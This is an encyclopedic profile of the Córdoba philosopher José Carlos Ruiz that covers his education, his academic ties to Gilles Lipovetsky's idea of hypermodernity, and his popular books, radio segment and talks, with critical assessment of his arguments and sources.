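# José Carlos Ruiz: philosopher, teacher and popular author at the University of Córdoba

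## Training, teaching and academic research

José Carlos Ruiz (born Córdoba, 1975) is a Spanish philosopher who teaches at the University of Córdoba and writes for people who have never studied philosophy. Most of these readers know him from *El arte de pensar* (2018), a popular book on critical thinking, or from his weekly slot on the radio network Cadena SER. He uses "critical thinking" to mean a trained habit of questioning what other people say and one's own desires and feelings, and he believes children can learn it. He worked in secondary schools for about twenty years before teaching full time at the university. His doctoral work dealt with people who treat building and displaying a self as their main task in life, a subject that also runs through his later books.

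### Seville, Paris and Córdoba

The plainest outline of his training is the profile in Priego Digital's *La empresa tojeña Muebles Ordóñez entre las 10 personas y entidades cordobesas* (2022), which lists a philosophy degree from the University of Seville and a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Córdoba, but does not mention Paris. It dates from February 2022, when the Junta de Andalucía, the regional government, gave him the Bandera de Andalucía for social sciences and letters, one of its awards for the province of Córdoba.

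Most of his publishers mention his studies in Paris, but they describe them differently. Planeta de Libros' *Una mujer educada* (2026), the press sheet for the paperback of his novel, describes him as "formado" (trained) at both Seville and the Sorbonne. Simon & Schuster's author page, *José Carlos Ruiz*, states that he "studied at" both. The book magazine Qué Leer reports that he finished his philosophy studies at the Sorbonne on a grant. Planeta de Libros' English-language rights page, *José Carlos Ruiz*, lists "studies completed at Sorbonne University", while the biography from Planeta de Livros, the group's Brazilian arm, gives him a degree and a doctorate but does not mention the Sorbonne.

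These biographies share so much wording that they amount to one account, which presumably comes from Ruiz himself. They and the Junta's profile are all consistent with a degree from Seville, the last part of which he spent in Paris on a grant, though this is an inference. Readers of the English versions could easily conclude that he has a French degree, but none of the biographies states this.

Ruiz's doctorate is somewhat better documented. Simon & Schuster describe it as a PhD in contemporary philosophy with a focus on hyperindividualism, but none of the biographies gives the thesis title or year. *Sobre la cultura hipermoderna* (Cejudo Córdoba, Montero Ariza and Ruiz Sánchez, 2011), an interview with the French thinker Gilles Lipovetsky in the Córdoba journal *Ámbitos*, lists José Carlos Ruiz Sánchez as a doctor of philosophy in its author note. The journal received the text on 17 October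 2011, so he had the doctorate by then.

Ruiz Sánchez, the interviewer, is very probably the same man as the popular author. Spaniards have two surnames and often drop the second in public, but Ruiz is a common name, so the shared name doesn't settle the matter. The second-hand bookseller Hamelyn lists the author of *El arte de pensar* as José Carlos Ruiz Sánchez, which would be weak evidence on its own. But the interviewer also had a philosophy doctorate and a tie to the University of Córdoba, signed his translation of the interview "J. C. Ruiz", and was questioning the thinker whose vocabulary the popular author used in his thesis.

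### Schoolteacher, then university teacher

In 2011 *Ámbitos* listed Ruiz as an honorary collaborator in the philosophy area of the university's Department of Social Sciences and Humanities, a title that Spanish universities generally give to people who earn their living elsewhere. He was almost certainly earning his in schools. According to the Junta's profile in Priego Digital, by February 2022 he was teaching full time at the university after twenty years in secondary education and *bachillerato*, the two years of schooling that lead to university entrance. He therefore began teaching around 2002 at the latest, in his mid-twenties. So he was probably a schoolteacher when he questioned Lipovetsky, and perhaps when he wrote his thesis. The biographies name none of the schools.

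His present rank is just as unclear. The Junta's profile describes him as "profesor a tiempo completo", a full-time teacher, and Toro (2025), in *José Carlos Ruiz*, an interview for the magazine *Ethic*, introduces him as "profesor de Filosofía". Neither phrase establishes his rank, because *profesor* in Spanish can mean anyone from a schoolteacher to the holder of a university chair. The English-language biographies that call him a "professor" lose this broad meaning in translation. The 2011 interview lists his colleague Rafael Cejudo as *profesor contratado doctor*, a specific grade of contract for staff with a doctorate, in the area of moral philosophy. No biography of Ruiz describes his post as precisely.

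His faculty is also unclear. Simon & Schuster says he teaches philosophy "at the University of Córdoba and the Faculty of Economics and Management", which suggests two employers, but the faculty may simply be the part of the university where he gives some of his classes. His fields are better documented. Planeta de Libros lists them as critical thinking, the philosophy of education and the philosophy of culture.

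### Hypermodernity and hyperindividualism

Both words come from Lipovetsky, who was born in Paris in 1944 and made his name in 1983 with *La era del vacío* ("The Era of Emptiness"), a book on the new individualism. He calls present-day society hypermodern because modern individualism, consumption and speed have become extreme. Cejudo Córdoba and colleagues introduce hypermodernity as the third of three great transformations. The first, modernity, brought the rise of reason. In the second, postmodernity, people lost faith in grand narratives about where history was heading and declared themselves autonomous, though they still lived by ideals taken from tradition. Since the end of the twentieth century, on this account, consumption has grown sharply, individualism has increased and people have put their faith in technical progress.

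Hyperindividualism is the form individualism takes in this last stage. People no longer get their wants from custom, so they have to produce their own, and they put much of their effort into making a self and showing it to others.

Lipovetsky sees the change most clearly in shopping. Two of his critics, the sociologists Alonso Benito and Fernández Rodríguez (2010), give the best short summary of his history of consumption in *Consumo e hipermodernidad*. He divides mass consumption into three phases. The first brought mass production at low prices and thin margins, along with department stores, advertising and brands. In the second, firms learned to research their markets and split them into segments, products went out of date faster, and pleasure became a respectable reason to buy. In the third, hyperconsumption, people buy above all for themselves. They want health, experiences and private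 happiness, and they choose goods that express who they are.

Once everyone has a right to happiness, it starts to look like a duty, and people who are not happy feel ashamed and guilty. Ruiz took up a closely related idea twelve years after the interview, in *Incompletos* (2023). He called it "post-happiness", meaning happiness that people pursue directly, whereas it used to come as a by-product of living well.

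### The interview with Lipovetsky

The three Córdoba authors interviewed Lipovetsky in person for a special section of *Ámbitos* on culture. Ruiz translated the answers from French, which is consistent with a student stay in Paris. They first asked whether people consume culture in the same way as everything else. Lipovetsky replied that it depends on education. He said people without it relate to culture as tourists do, enjoying how a thing looks and then moving on. He saw two solutions, technology and teaching art in school so that pupils can connect what they see with the history of their own civilisation.

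Lipovetsky's case for technology is the most interesting part of the interview for readers of Ruiz's later work. Lipovetsky said that hyperindividualism includes a desire for recognition and participation as well as consumption. The French writer Guy Debord had described a "society of the spectacle" made up of passive onlookers, but Lipovetsky thought the internet had cast doubt on that theory. People who had once sat watching television were now writing blogs, posting videos and giving away their own music, often as amateurs. In his view, making something obliges people to stop and think about what they want to do.

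This 2011 view of people displaying themselves online is hopeful. Ruiz later kept the description but became much less hopeful. He distinguished the real self, who lives the life, from the virtual self shown on social networks, and treated the same wish for recognition as a problem. In *Incompletos*, he sets out an ideal of "elegant thinking", which values discretion over display.

The interviewers then asked whether cultural policy no longer aimed to educate, as André Malraux had intended when he created France's ministry of culture. Lipovetsky supported that aim but thought the method had failed. He said that governments can build museums everywhere and the same people will visit them. Barely one per cent of the population goes to see contemporary art, he said, and most of them understand nothing. He argued that "the true cultural policy is educational policy" and that the money should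 go to schools, because a person's taste forms there and not later.

Asked whether producers or consumers impose the constant novelty of fashion, Ruiz said both contribute. Producers need novelty because sales fall when they repeat a model, but they could not create the appetite for it alone. Consumers who have broken with tradition are already open to new things.

The sharpest exchange concerned the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that culture is whatever survives the passage of time. Lipovetsky found this too rigid. He argued that a passion that lasts a month is real while it lasts, and so is the feeling a pop song stirs for two weeks. The film *Titanic*, he said, makes people cry over love unto death, a theme it shares with Shakespeare. He called himself a relativist in these matters because nobody can prove that one film is better than another the way one proves a theorem.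 He thought critics should therefore introduce people to works they do not know rather than pass judgment on the works.

His interviewers challenged this, asking whether we can know anything without first setting up a hierarchy. Lipovetsky conceded that history has left one behind, and that schools should teach Shakespeare and Cervantes because pupils already know the rock music and stars of their own day. The policy is reasonable but awkward for a relativist, because there are a great many old works that pupils do not know, and somebody has to choose among them. If the reason for choosing Cervantes is that he has lasted, Lipovetsky is relying on Arendt's test after all.

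The last question was about cinema. Lipovetsky said that film no longer dominates entertainment as it did until the 1950s, but that it has succeeded in another way, because politics, sport, advertising and even architecture have borrowed its stars and staging.

Of these themes, Ruiz made education his own. He and his colleagues had already written in their introduction that people will need a new understanding of education if they are to stop identifying happiness with buying things. His remedy differs somewhat from Lipovetsky's, who wants schools to introduce pupils to works they would otherwise never encounter. Ruiz wants to train pupils to ask questions, including about themselves, which they could in principle learn without reading *Don Quixote*.

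### How well does the theory stand up?

The year before the interview appeared, Alonso Benito and Fernández Rodríguez, both of the Autonomous University of Madrid, published a long and unfriendly review of the theory behind it. They argue, among other things, that Lipovetsky collects press stories, assorted surveys and unsystematic observations, nearly all second-hand, and selects whatever illustrates a thesis he already holds. They also say that he cannot date the end of postmodernity precisely and that his phases of consumption have the historical value of a comic book. The interview contains a small example of this loose use of evidence, since it gives no source for the figure of one per cent for contemporary art.

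They also object that the theory describes a single "hypermodern individual" rather than actual people. Real societies contain groups with different incomes and conflicting interests, but Lipovetsky's portrait fits a middle-class city dweller. The job losses, industrial closures and rising inequality of the same decades hardly appear in it. They draw on the French sociologist Robert Castel, who pointed out that many people are individuals by default. These people are on their own because they lack the means to take part in a common project, which has little to do with designing a self. This seems to me the most important objection.

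 If Castel is right, hyperindividualism is the predicament of some people under a name that covers everybody.

The charge that Lipovetsky celebrates consumption fits his early books much better than his later ones. According to the two critics' summary, by the 2000s he was writing about insecure work, broken relationships, and depression and anxiety that rise while most people say they are happy. In *El nuevo orden del tiempo*, García Vázquez attributes to him the view that consumer society has some of the potential of the Enlightenment but has trouble keeping its promise of happiness. Cremades (2020), reporting on a lecture at the Instituto de Empresa, a Spanish business school, attributes an even gloomier view to him, that consumer society manipulates people and individualism makes victims of them.

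Scholars have also given Lipovetsky more of the close study that Alonso Benito and Fernández Rodríguez found missing in 2010. Valcárcel Fernández (2020) wrote a doctoral thesis on him at Santiago de Compostela, *Racionalidad hipermoderna y dinámica social en Gilles Lipovetsky*, and Macave and Mechiço (2024) examined the contradictory tendencies of his hypermodern individual in *Desconstruindo o individualismo hipermoderno*. This attention does not prove him right, and none of these studies adds the data or the social classes missing from his account.

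A better defence is to narrow the theory's claims. An essayist may describe a way of living without survey evidence and leave readers to check the description against their own lives. Alonso Benito and Fernández Rodríguez would accept this, but they reject essays that claim to diagnose a whole age. Used in this narrower way, the idea suits Ruiz's popular work fairly well, because he asks readers to examine their own wish for display, and the description only needs to fit those readers. The introduction in *Ámbitos*, however, presents hypermodernity as a stage that society has reached, and it does not address the criticism.

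### Publications, advice and training

The interview is one of the few identifiable pieces of Ruiz's academic work. His publishers' biographies describe research on the philosophy of culture, hypermodern society and philosophy in everyday life, but they list no journal articles, only books for teachers, children and general readers. This makes him easier to assess as a teacher and popular writer than as a researcher.

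The main source for Ruiz's work outside the classroom is again Planeta de Libros. According to its press sheet, he has been a visiting lecturer at universities in Latin America and Europe, and has advised on methods for teaching critical thinking in international projects of the Spanish educational publishers Santillana and SM. Simon & Schuster adds that he has designed courses on visual education and on applied philosophy in the classroom. He also trains company staff in critical thinking and in what Planeta calls "humanist leadership". Neither Planeta nor Simon & Schuster names the universities, projects or companies, or gives any dates.

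## Books, from teaching manuals to a novel

Ruiz's six best-known books appeared between 2017 and 2025. He started with advice for people who teach and bring up children, went on to essays for adults, and then wrote a novel. In the essays he repeatedly complains that people are so busy chasing happiness and showing themselves to others that they have stopped thinking, though the remedy he proposes varies more than the complaint.

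The earliest of the six books is *De Platón a Batman* (2017). Planeta de Livros gives its full subtitle, which means "a manual for educating with wisdom and values". His publishers' biographies don't describe its argument.

### Critical thinking for adults and children

Berenice published *El arte de pensar* in April 2018, for adults with no background in philosophy. Ruiz begins the book by calling happiness a curse. People now feel obliged to be happy, he writes, and they copy their idea of happiness from others while believing it is their own. They also confuse feeling happy with being happy. Businesses sell the feeling in small doses, mostly as experiences, and offer far more than anyone could try.

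People therefore work through a checklist. Ruiz's examples include fashionable restaurants, unmissable trips, Friday brunch, mindfulness sessions, tattoos and marathons. They tick off each item after posting it on Facebook or Instagram. Many of the doses soon go out of fashion, so people hurry, grow anxious and have no time to reflect.

He blames this on "the System", his name for free-market capitalism, which he accuses of the perfect crime. He says it has left critical thinking for dead and put an obedient copy in its place, so nobody notices the loss. This is the weakest part of the introduction. Ruiz treats an economic system as a schemer and counts climate change and terrorism among its smokescreens. The charge is also very hard to test, because anyone who sees no crime counts as further proof that the System hid it well. Nor does he need a plot to explain the hurry, since firms competing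 for people's free time could produce it without anyone intending to stop people thinking.

Ruiz has an unusual definition of critical thinking, which is knowing the circumstances that surround us and other people and interpreting the context properly. He says people who can do both are more likely to succeed in whatever they plan to do with their lives. José Ortega y Gasset made the word "circumstance" famous in Spanish philosophy with the line "I am I and my circumstance", and Ruiz devotes a chapter to him.

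The definition explains his hostility to self-help. He describes a trade that sells people one kind of book promising that effort and passion will get them anything, and another to console them when this fails. Both give everyone the same instructions, whereas Ruiz wants readers to work out what suits their own situation. But his definition has no standard for telling a good argument from a bad one. Most accounts of critical thinking include weighing evidence and checking whether a conclusion follows, and someone who knows their own circumstances well can still fail at both. The book partly fills this gap with chapters on doubt, which draw on the Spanish philosopher Victoria Camps and the ancient sceptic Pyrrho.

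He applies the habit to the Spanish saying "happier than a partridge" by asking what partridges have to be happy about. The saying uses a partridge simply because *perdiz* rhymes with *feliz*. However, Spanish fairy tales end with the couple living happily and eating partridges, which were a delicacy for the rich, and a child who hears this ending often enough learns to connect happiness with money. Ruiz admits that the etymology is partly guesswork, but the exercise is a good one for a classroom because students ask where a common phrase came from and what it takes for granted.

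Most chapters pair a philosopher with an everyday trouble. The book uses Aristotle for anxiety, Montaigne for self-esteem, Hobbes for fear, Seneca for anger and Bertrand Russell for envy, which Ruiz brings up to date with a section on Facebook. He draws on the psychologist Barry Schwartz for the strain of having too many choices. According to Diversion Books' *The Art of Thinking*, the American publisher's page for the translation, Socrates and Plato also teach readers maieutics, the art of drawing out the truth by asking the right questions.

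The chapter on the Stoic Epictetus contains the exercise that is easiest to apply in other situations, which is to sort one's troubles into those that depend on oneself and those that do not. When a photograph gets few likes, for example, the likes depend on other people, but the person who posted it chose to do so and decides how much the response matters. The exercise may show that person which part of the disappointment they can change.

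Ruiz's main claim is that happiness is a way of being, which people can learn by thinking well. His opening pages cite only one piece of empirical evidence, the Harvard Study of Adult Development. By his account, it began in 1938 with about 700 men, nearly 300 of them Harvard students and the other 400 from a poor part of Boston. The researchers found that the men who relied on family, friends and community did best.

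This is decent evidence that good relationships and happiness go together. It is weaker evidence that one causes the other, since cheerful, healthy people presumably find it easier to keep their friends, and it is not evidence about critical thinking. Ruiz links critical thinking to happiness himself by adding that the relationships must be "intelligent." To support him, researchers would have to show that people who reason better also have better friendships, or that training in his method makes people happier than similar people without it.

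The English edition, *The Art of Thinking*, translated by Ezra E. Fitz, came out on 26 May 2026 and got a lukewarm review in Kirkus Reviews. The reviewer found "little new" in it and thought much of the advice would seem unchallenging to readers brought up on self-help, but liked its "comforting familiarity". The reviewer ended by calling it "a welcome compendium of self-help guidance", an awkward compliment for an author who opens by attacking self-help. The passages quoted in the review partly support that description. One warns that comparing yourself with others rarely brings joy, which is sound advice but also the kind of general instruction that Ruiz objects to in other people's books.

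Diversion Books' marketing does not help him here, since it presents the translation as the place "where The Daily Stoic meets How to Think", after two popular titles. Six months later, in *Juan Carlos Ruiz*, an interview by Sánchez (2026) for the Spanish news site El Plural, an Andalusian philosopher criticised the commercialisation of Stoicism. The headline gives his first name as Juan Carlos, but the interview also covers hyperindividualism and education, so he is probably José Carlos Ruiz and the site got the name wrong. He also says there that meritocracy does not exist. *El arte de pensar* already has a chapter on merit and another on work as a swindle.

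The book is nevertheless his great commercial success. In its press sheet for his next essay, *Filosofía ante el desánimo*, Ediciones Destino says the earlier book sold more than 100,000 copies, but gives no date or breakdown by country. On the press sheet for his novel, the same publisher advertises "more than 100,000 readers" directly after the titles of three of his books, which makes it less clear what the number refers to.

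*El arte de pensar para niños* ("the art of thinking for children") followed in August 2019. Despite the title, Ruiz wrote it for adults. The bookseller Hamelyn's summary describes a simple method that parents and educators can use to train children to tell reality from fiction and to develop a balanced personality. SureShot Books' summary adds that teachers and parents have used the method for years, which suggests that it is practical. Neither summary mentions any comparison between children who had the training and children who did not, so it is unclear whether the method works.

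### How people become discouraged

*Filosofía ante el desánimo* ("Philosophy in the Face of Discouragement") is a collection of ten essays for general readers, on subjects such as identity, love, friendship, age, pain and pleasure. It came out in 2021. Destino's press sheet gives the month as June, while *Philosophy To Face Discouragement*, Planeta de Libros' page for foreign publishers, gives January. That page also lists a sale of rights to Alpina in Italy.

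The press sheet summarizes the argument most neatly. It lists the pressure to stand out, the checklists, the habit of piling up experiences to post them, the painful gap between the real and the virtual self, and the demand that free time be productive. According to the sheet, these lead to "chronic discouragement" if left unexamined, and few medicines for it work better than philosophy. The wording is the publisher's, but it seems to follow Ruiz closely, since the sentence about medicine is nearly identical to one quoted from page 308 of the book in a Polish review, *José Carlos Ruiz, Filosofía ante el desánimo* (Jeszka, 2022).

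Ruiz's own reasoning is easier to follow in *Educar la Personalidad* (Ruiz, 2023), an extract he chose for a teachers' magazine published by Santillana in Colombia. He starts from a feeling of always lacking something immaterial. He argues that people respond by trying to be singular. Knowing themselves is no longer enough, because they must also exhibit their achievements, feelings and opinions, and anything impersonal seems like a failure.

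The trouble begins when people adopt a successful identity that is far from their real personality. Ruiz thinks of personality as inherited temperament plus a character formed by education, and people can't change either at will. They put all their effort into merging with the invented identity, and the strain eventually wears them down. This identity also has an online form, the virtual self, which he often calls the avatar. To feed it, people gather experiences and immediately regurgitate them on social networks before getting any benefit from them, a habit he calls "emotional bulimia".

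His best example, a holiday, also shows how free time turns into work. Before leaving home, the traveller has reserved the restaurants, bought the tickets, read the reviews and looked round the hotel in 3D. The sights are the ones everybody photographs, and visiting them has become a duty. On arrival, the traveller has little left to discover and mostly recognises things already seen on a screen. The traveller is also gathering material for the avatar, and only what can be photographed is useful for that. "We follow routes, but we do not travel," Ruiz writes. By the end, the traveller has completed a plan and taken some pictures, but may wonder why the holiday was not more enjoyable.

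This description is sharp, and many readers will recognise themselves in it. Ruiz's comparison with the past is much weaker. He says that before the internet, simply leaving the house was an exercise in constant wonder, but he offers no evidence, and tourists were following guidebooks to the same famous sights long before smartphones existed.

He also says that people used to keep up rituals that tied them to home, such as weekly letters, postcards, a telephone call at nine every evening, or a sausage and a bottle of oil in the suitcase. He compares these rituals to a taut thread. Because it held people to one place, everywhere else seemed strange and going away was an adventure. Now that people can contact home from anywhere, the thread hardly tightens.

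The postcard is an awkward case for Ruiz, since it was also a picture of a famous sight that people sent so that others would see it. He could answer that a postcard went to one person and maintained a bond, whereas a post goes to an audience. That difference is real, but it depends on whom the message is for, not on the technology, and a daily video call to one's mother also maintains a bond with one person. The thread wasn't good for everybody, either. Ruiz himself describes neighbourhood, school and social class as a weight that people carried, and some of them were surely glad to be rid of it.

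The last step, from strain to chronic discouragement, has the least evidence, though it needs the most. It would help to know whether travellers who agree not to post enjoy their trips more than those who post as usual, and whether people's mood falls as the gap grows between how they live and how they present themselves. Even a clear link would not show which causes which, because discouraged people may turn to their screens for comfort.

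Other essays in the book apply the same pattern to relationships. Jeszka reports that Ruiz uses the term *amor-conexión* (love as a connection) for what dating apps offer, because an algorithm that matches people by their listed traits removes spontaneity and mystery. Ruiz writes that friendship feeds on presence and needs no batteries. He compares thinking to walking, which takes a small child great effort and then becomes automatic. Adults appreciate it only when an injury or a quarantine takes it away. He accepts that philosophy will be hard to popularise because it is tiring and sometimes boring. Jeszka admires these ideas and does not question the evidence for them.

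*Ruiz, José Carlos*, Juan Santos's (2021) review in the Jesuit journal *Razón y Fe*, is friendly but more critical. Santos classes the book as popular philosophy, not self-help, and praises it for connecting university research with people who have little time to read. He notes that Ruiz never explains the order of the ten essays. He mainly objects that Ruiz wants to change the person rather than the world, and asks for no commitment beyond responsibility for oneself.

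The objection is strong, especially given Ruiz's earlier book, *El arte de pensar*, in which he says the market economy has caused the damage. If he is right, private reflection looks like a small response. It may help a reader resist the checklist, but the firms that profit from checklists will carry on as before.

### Elegant thinking and post-happiness

Ruiz partly answers this objection in *Incompletos* (January 2023), which gives much more importance to other people and the community. The fullest account of the book is Buil Zamorano's review, *Ruiz, José Carlos. Incompletos* (2023), in the Seville philosophy journal *Thémata*, which quotes it at length. The title, "Incomplete", refers to the feeling described at the start of the extract from the previous book. Ruiz now attributes that feeling to a diet too rich in emotions, which leaves people unable to use their minds properly. He calls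 this "mental indigence" and says it weakens imagination, doubt and suspicion.

He wrote the book partly because he thinks philosophers have abandoned the subject of happiness to coaches and self-help authors. He explains post-happiness historically. Before globalisation, he says, people tried to make a decent life for themselves and came across happiness on the way. Now they regard it as a natural right and even a duty to themselves, separate from their duties to others and close to mere pleasure.

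This is partly right, but the history is too simple. The American Declaration of Independence listed the pursuit of happiness among people's rights in 1776. Ruiz allows for the Enlightenment by saying that its ideal of happiness was social, so the change he describes becomes one in whether people pursue happiness together, rather than whether they pursue it at all.

Aristotle, whom Ruiz wants to bring back, is harder to reconcile with his view that happiness is found along the way rather than pursued. Aristotle thought happiness was the highest aim of human action, and hardly something people find by accident. The two views are compatible if happiness consists in living well, because a person can then aim at it only by acting well. But the contrast between pursuing happiness and finding it then matters little compared with which idea of happiness people have. Ruiz, after all, told readers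 of *El arte de pensar* that they could learn to be happy.

Psychologists could test part of the claim by encouraging some people to value their own happiness highly, leaving others alone, and seeing which group enjoys a pleasant evening more. The historical part depends on letters, sermons and diaries, because no experiment can recover how medieval farmers thought about happiness. Buil Zamorano accepts the history without asking for such sources.

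Ruiz's remedy is elegant thinking. He points out that "elegance" is related to the Latin *eligere*, to choose, and concludes that an elegant person knows how to choose. Choosing well covers the whole of life and takes reflection. He contrasts elegance with going viral, saying that people admire what is elegant but consume what is viral. *Incompletos*, published by Ediciones Destino, adds that the elegant person does not strive to stand out from the crowd, and that people today have destroyed the value of discretion.

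The etymology is a pleasant introduction, but it proves nothing. Someone might choose with great care and still like to show off, so Ruiz needs a separate reason for connecting good choices with discretion. The most likely reason is that people who perform for an audience let the audience choose for them. This is a reasonable argument and fits his remark that we boast of our individuality and then expose it in search of likes, but it doesn't establish which choices are good. Elegance has also long been associated with money and leisure, and the publisher's phrase about rising to "a distinguished life" sounds rather like the wish to stand out that Ruiz criticised two years earlier.

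His harshest charge is that people have become consumers of one another, which he calls *otrofagia*, roughly "other-eating". In his words, the other person becomes prey whose main purpose is to satisfy the ego's appetite, an "other-for-me" and no longer a fellow human being. The dating apps he discusses in his previous book are a good example. Users look through one another's faces and lists of traits, ask what each person could do for them, and discard most in a second or two.

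How far this extends beyond the apps is uncertain. Ruiz himself says that the same self-absorbed period has seen the biggest charity campaigns in history. He presents this as a paradox of the age, but it might mean that the charge is too broad. Figures on volunteering, giving and close friendships over several decades would show whether people treat each other worse in general, or only while using websites that encourage it.

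Ruiz contrasts this with what Buil Zamorano calls a republican view of happiness, following Aristotle, in which people need others and a political community to live well. This is a better answer to Juan Santos than anything in *Filosofía ante el desánimo*. But elegance is still a virtue that each reader has to acquire alone, and Ruiz's proposal does not make clear what the community should do differently.

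### A novel about a philosopher

*Una mujer educada* ("An Educated Woman"), Ruiz's first work of fiction, came out on 19 February 2025. Its heroine, Eva, is forty-three and divorced. She has achieved her two aims in life, a university chair in philosophy and a child, when doctors tell her she has terminal cancer and only months to live. Her baby daughter, Lucía, will not remember her, so Eva decides to write one last book to guide the girl through life. According to Planeta de Libros, she draws on her diaries, her family's history, her lovers and her conversations with the man who looks after her.

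The novel's subjects include guilt, punishment, sincerity, seduction and loneliness. Pedro Sánchez Felguera, who interviewed Ruiz for the magazine *Ethic*, names Arendt, Kant, Foucault, Schopenhauer, Aristotle and Lipovetsky among the philosophers in it. Much of the teaching happens in conversation. Ruiz told Sánchez Felguera that conversation is more a craft than an art, because learning it takes good teachers, time, practice and somebody to talk to. The form suits his ideas better than an essay does. Eva puts her life on show, as people do online, but for one reader whom she loves.

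The magazine *Qué Leer* calls it a novel of initiation into philosophy and life. The obvious comparison is Jostein Gaarder's *Sophie's World*, in which a girl learns the history of philosophy. When the magazine asked Ruiz which book he would never give as a present, he named *Sophie's World* and the Marquis de Sade's *The 120 Days of Sodom*.

The paperback appeared on 20 May 2026, six days before the English *Art of Thinking*. Planeta de Libros's accompanying author biography lists no later book, so the novel was still his most recent new book that spring.

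## Radio, press and talks on digital culture and artificial intelligence

Ruiz has a segment on Cadena SER, one of Spain's biggest radio networks, called "Más Platón y menos WhatsApp" ("more Plato and less WhatsApp"). The name plays on *Más Platón y menos Prozac*, the Spanish title of a bestseller in which the philosopher Lou Marinoff recommended philosophy to people who might otherwise have turned to therapy or pills.

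### The radio segment

Planeta de Livros describes the segment as weekly. Priego Digital reports that Ruiz contributes to *La Ventana*, Carles Francino's afternoon programme on the same network, so the segment is presumably part of it.

The segment's dates are harder to establish. The Planeta de Livros profile mentions no book later than 2019, which suggests that he was already on air before *Filosofía ante el desánimo* came out in 2021. A biography published with one of his talks in March 2025 still describes the segment in the present tense. Simon & Schuster's author page, which lists the 2026 translation of *El arte de pensar*, says he "has served as a philosophical advisor on national radio". Perhaps he has stopped, or perhaps the wording just comes from the translation of his Spanish biography.

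A copy of an undated post under Ruiz's name, saved in the public bookmark collection *teewinyou985's Pocket*, is faint evidence of one episode. The post announces education as the day's subject and quotes Plato's advice that people who do intense intellectual work must also do gymnastics, and that people who train their bodies must care for their souls through music and philosophy.

The passage comes from the *Timaeus*. Plato argues there, in almost medical terms, that people need to exercise both mind and body, because a mind too strong for its body wears the body out and a body too strong for its mind makes the mind dull. It is unknown how Ruiz applied this on air, but it suits a programme that encourages listeners to put down their phones and do something else for a while.

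Ruiz returned to education in print in October 2022 with *Un corazón cultivado* ("a cultivated heart"), an article for Santillana's magazine for teachers (Ruiz, 2022). It starts from the origins of the verb *educar*. One group of meanings is about leading and guiding, which is the work of adults, and the other is about drawing out the potential that the pupil already has.

Plato advised sending the bookish child to the running track and the athletic child to books. A teacher who only drew out what was already there would leave both children with what they already preferred. To follow Plato's advice, the teacher has to guide them, which requires some idea of what a complete person is like. Critical thinking as Ruiz understands it also needs guidance, because a child who never questions anything is unlikely to start unprompted.

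Radio is an awkward medium for this sort of teaching. Ruiz regards teaching and conversation as crafts, which take practice. A listener can hear him ask a good question but can't try one and have him correct it. The segment can show people what the habit is like, and perhaps make them want it, but they have to practise it elsewhere.

### The Bandera de Andalucía

In 2022, the Junta de Andalucía gave Ruiz its Bandera de Andalucía for social sciences and letters, one of ten awards to people and organisations from the province of Córdoba. The awards mark Andalusia Day, 28 February, and the Junta scheduled that year's ceremony for 25 February at the city's conference centre. Antonio Repullo, the Junta's delegate in the province, said the winners had worked for the benefit of society and represented the region's values in an exemplary way.

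The prize is a civic honour. The other winners included the actress Macarena Gómez, the singer Antonio José, the chef Paco Morales, a handball club from Puente Genil and a bathroom furniture maker. A separate award for research, science and health went to Aurora Galván, a biochemist at the University of Córdoba who studies how algae use nitrogen.

Priego Digital's report on the awards calls Ruiz a "philosopher and promoter of critical thinking" who is best known for books that bring philosophy to the general public. It also mentions his radio work, his regular contributions to newspapers and cultural supplements, and his essays on philosophy and education, but no research findings. The award is good evidence that his popular work had made him a public figure in Andalusia by early 2022, but it shows little about his standing among philosophers.

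Córdoba ciudad de las ideas ("Córdoba, city of ideas"), an undated programme of public discussions on a University of Córdoba website, similarly bills him as "Filósofo y divulgador" ("philosopher and populariser"). It pairs him with Emma Ingala, a philosopher at the Complutense University of Madrid, and presents them as two very different thinkers on the place of thought in today's culture. The organisers complained that schools had given philosophy a marginal place in the curriculum and that people sometimes distrusted it in a world ruled by economics.

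### Procrustes and the screen

The best-documented of his talks is *Procusto, un mito contra la polarización* ("Procrustes, a myth against polarisation"), which lasts an hour and a quarter. The Spanish bank BBVA released it as a podcast on 10 March 2025, as part of its educational talk series Aprendemos juntos. Ruiz accuses free-market capitalism of abandoning critical thinking, which makes a bank an unusual host for him, but the series gives him an audience beyond the people who buy his books.

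According to the biography published with the talk, he had taught at the university for the previous ten years. This probably overlapped with his twenty years in schools, since he was about fifty and would otherwise have started teaching at around twenty.

Ruiz uses Greek myths to explain present-day society. One is the myth of Procrustes, a bandit who made travellers lie on his bed, then stretched those who were too short for it and cut down those who were too tall. Its likely moral is that people in a polarised society treat one another similarly, accepting only what fits an opinion they already hold.

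Much of the talk concerns social networks. Ruiz warns that the avatar, or virtual self, must not become the centre of a person's life. He wants young people to settle on a code of values and nourish their "real self" before they enter the virtual world. He argues that people who look at a screen without any judgement of their own let what they see there form it.

This position is more careful than the title of his radio segment suggests. If the harm comes from looking at a screen without judgement, an adult who knows what they are looking for may not be harmed. The argument applies mainly to young people, who have not had time to develop judgement and, on Ruiz's account, should not get it from the screen. Parents and teachers therefore have to go first, so education is again a matter of guiding.

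The difficult part is deciding how long they should take. A family can fairly easily keep an eight-year-old away from social networks while it teaches honesty and kindness. A fifteen-year-old is still working out what to believe about politics, sex, religion and money, much of it with friends, who are online. If Ruiz means that the code must be complete first, few people would be ready before adulthood. If he means only that a child should have started on it, the advice is sensible, but most parents would probably say they already follow it.

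The advice is also in tension with the myth. Procrustes had a fixed standard, and his crime was forcing every visitor to fit it. A young person who goes online with a firm code of values could easily treat strangers' opinions the same way, and firm values are common among people who argue angrily online.

Ruiz could reply that his code includes the habit of questioning that code, and in the talk he does offer critical thinking as the antidote. But then young people need practice listening to those who disagree with them, as well as a period of shelter. Some, particularly in small towns where everyone thinks alike, may find people who disagree with them more easily online.

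### Has he turned to artificial intelligence?

Ruiz has mostly drawn his examples from the technology his readers were using at the time. *El arte de pensar* dealt with Facebook and Instagram in 2018, the radio segment took its name from WhatsApp, and *Filosofía ante el desánimo* added dating apps in 2021. Chatbots would be a likely next example, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and teachers were soon arguing about it.

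In March 2023, Ruiz told readers of Santillana's magazine that his latest work was about new influences on identity. He thought it was becoming harder to build a stable and balanced personality, especially for young people. His talk for BBVA two years later was still about avatars and social networks.

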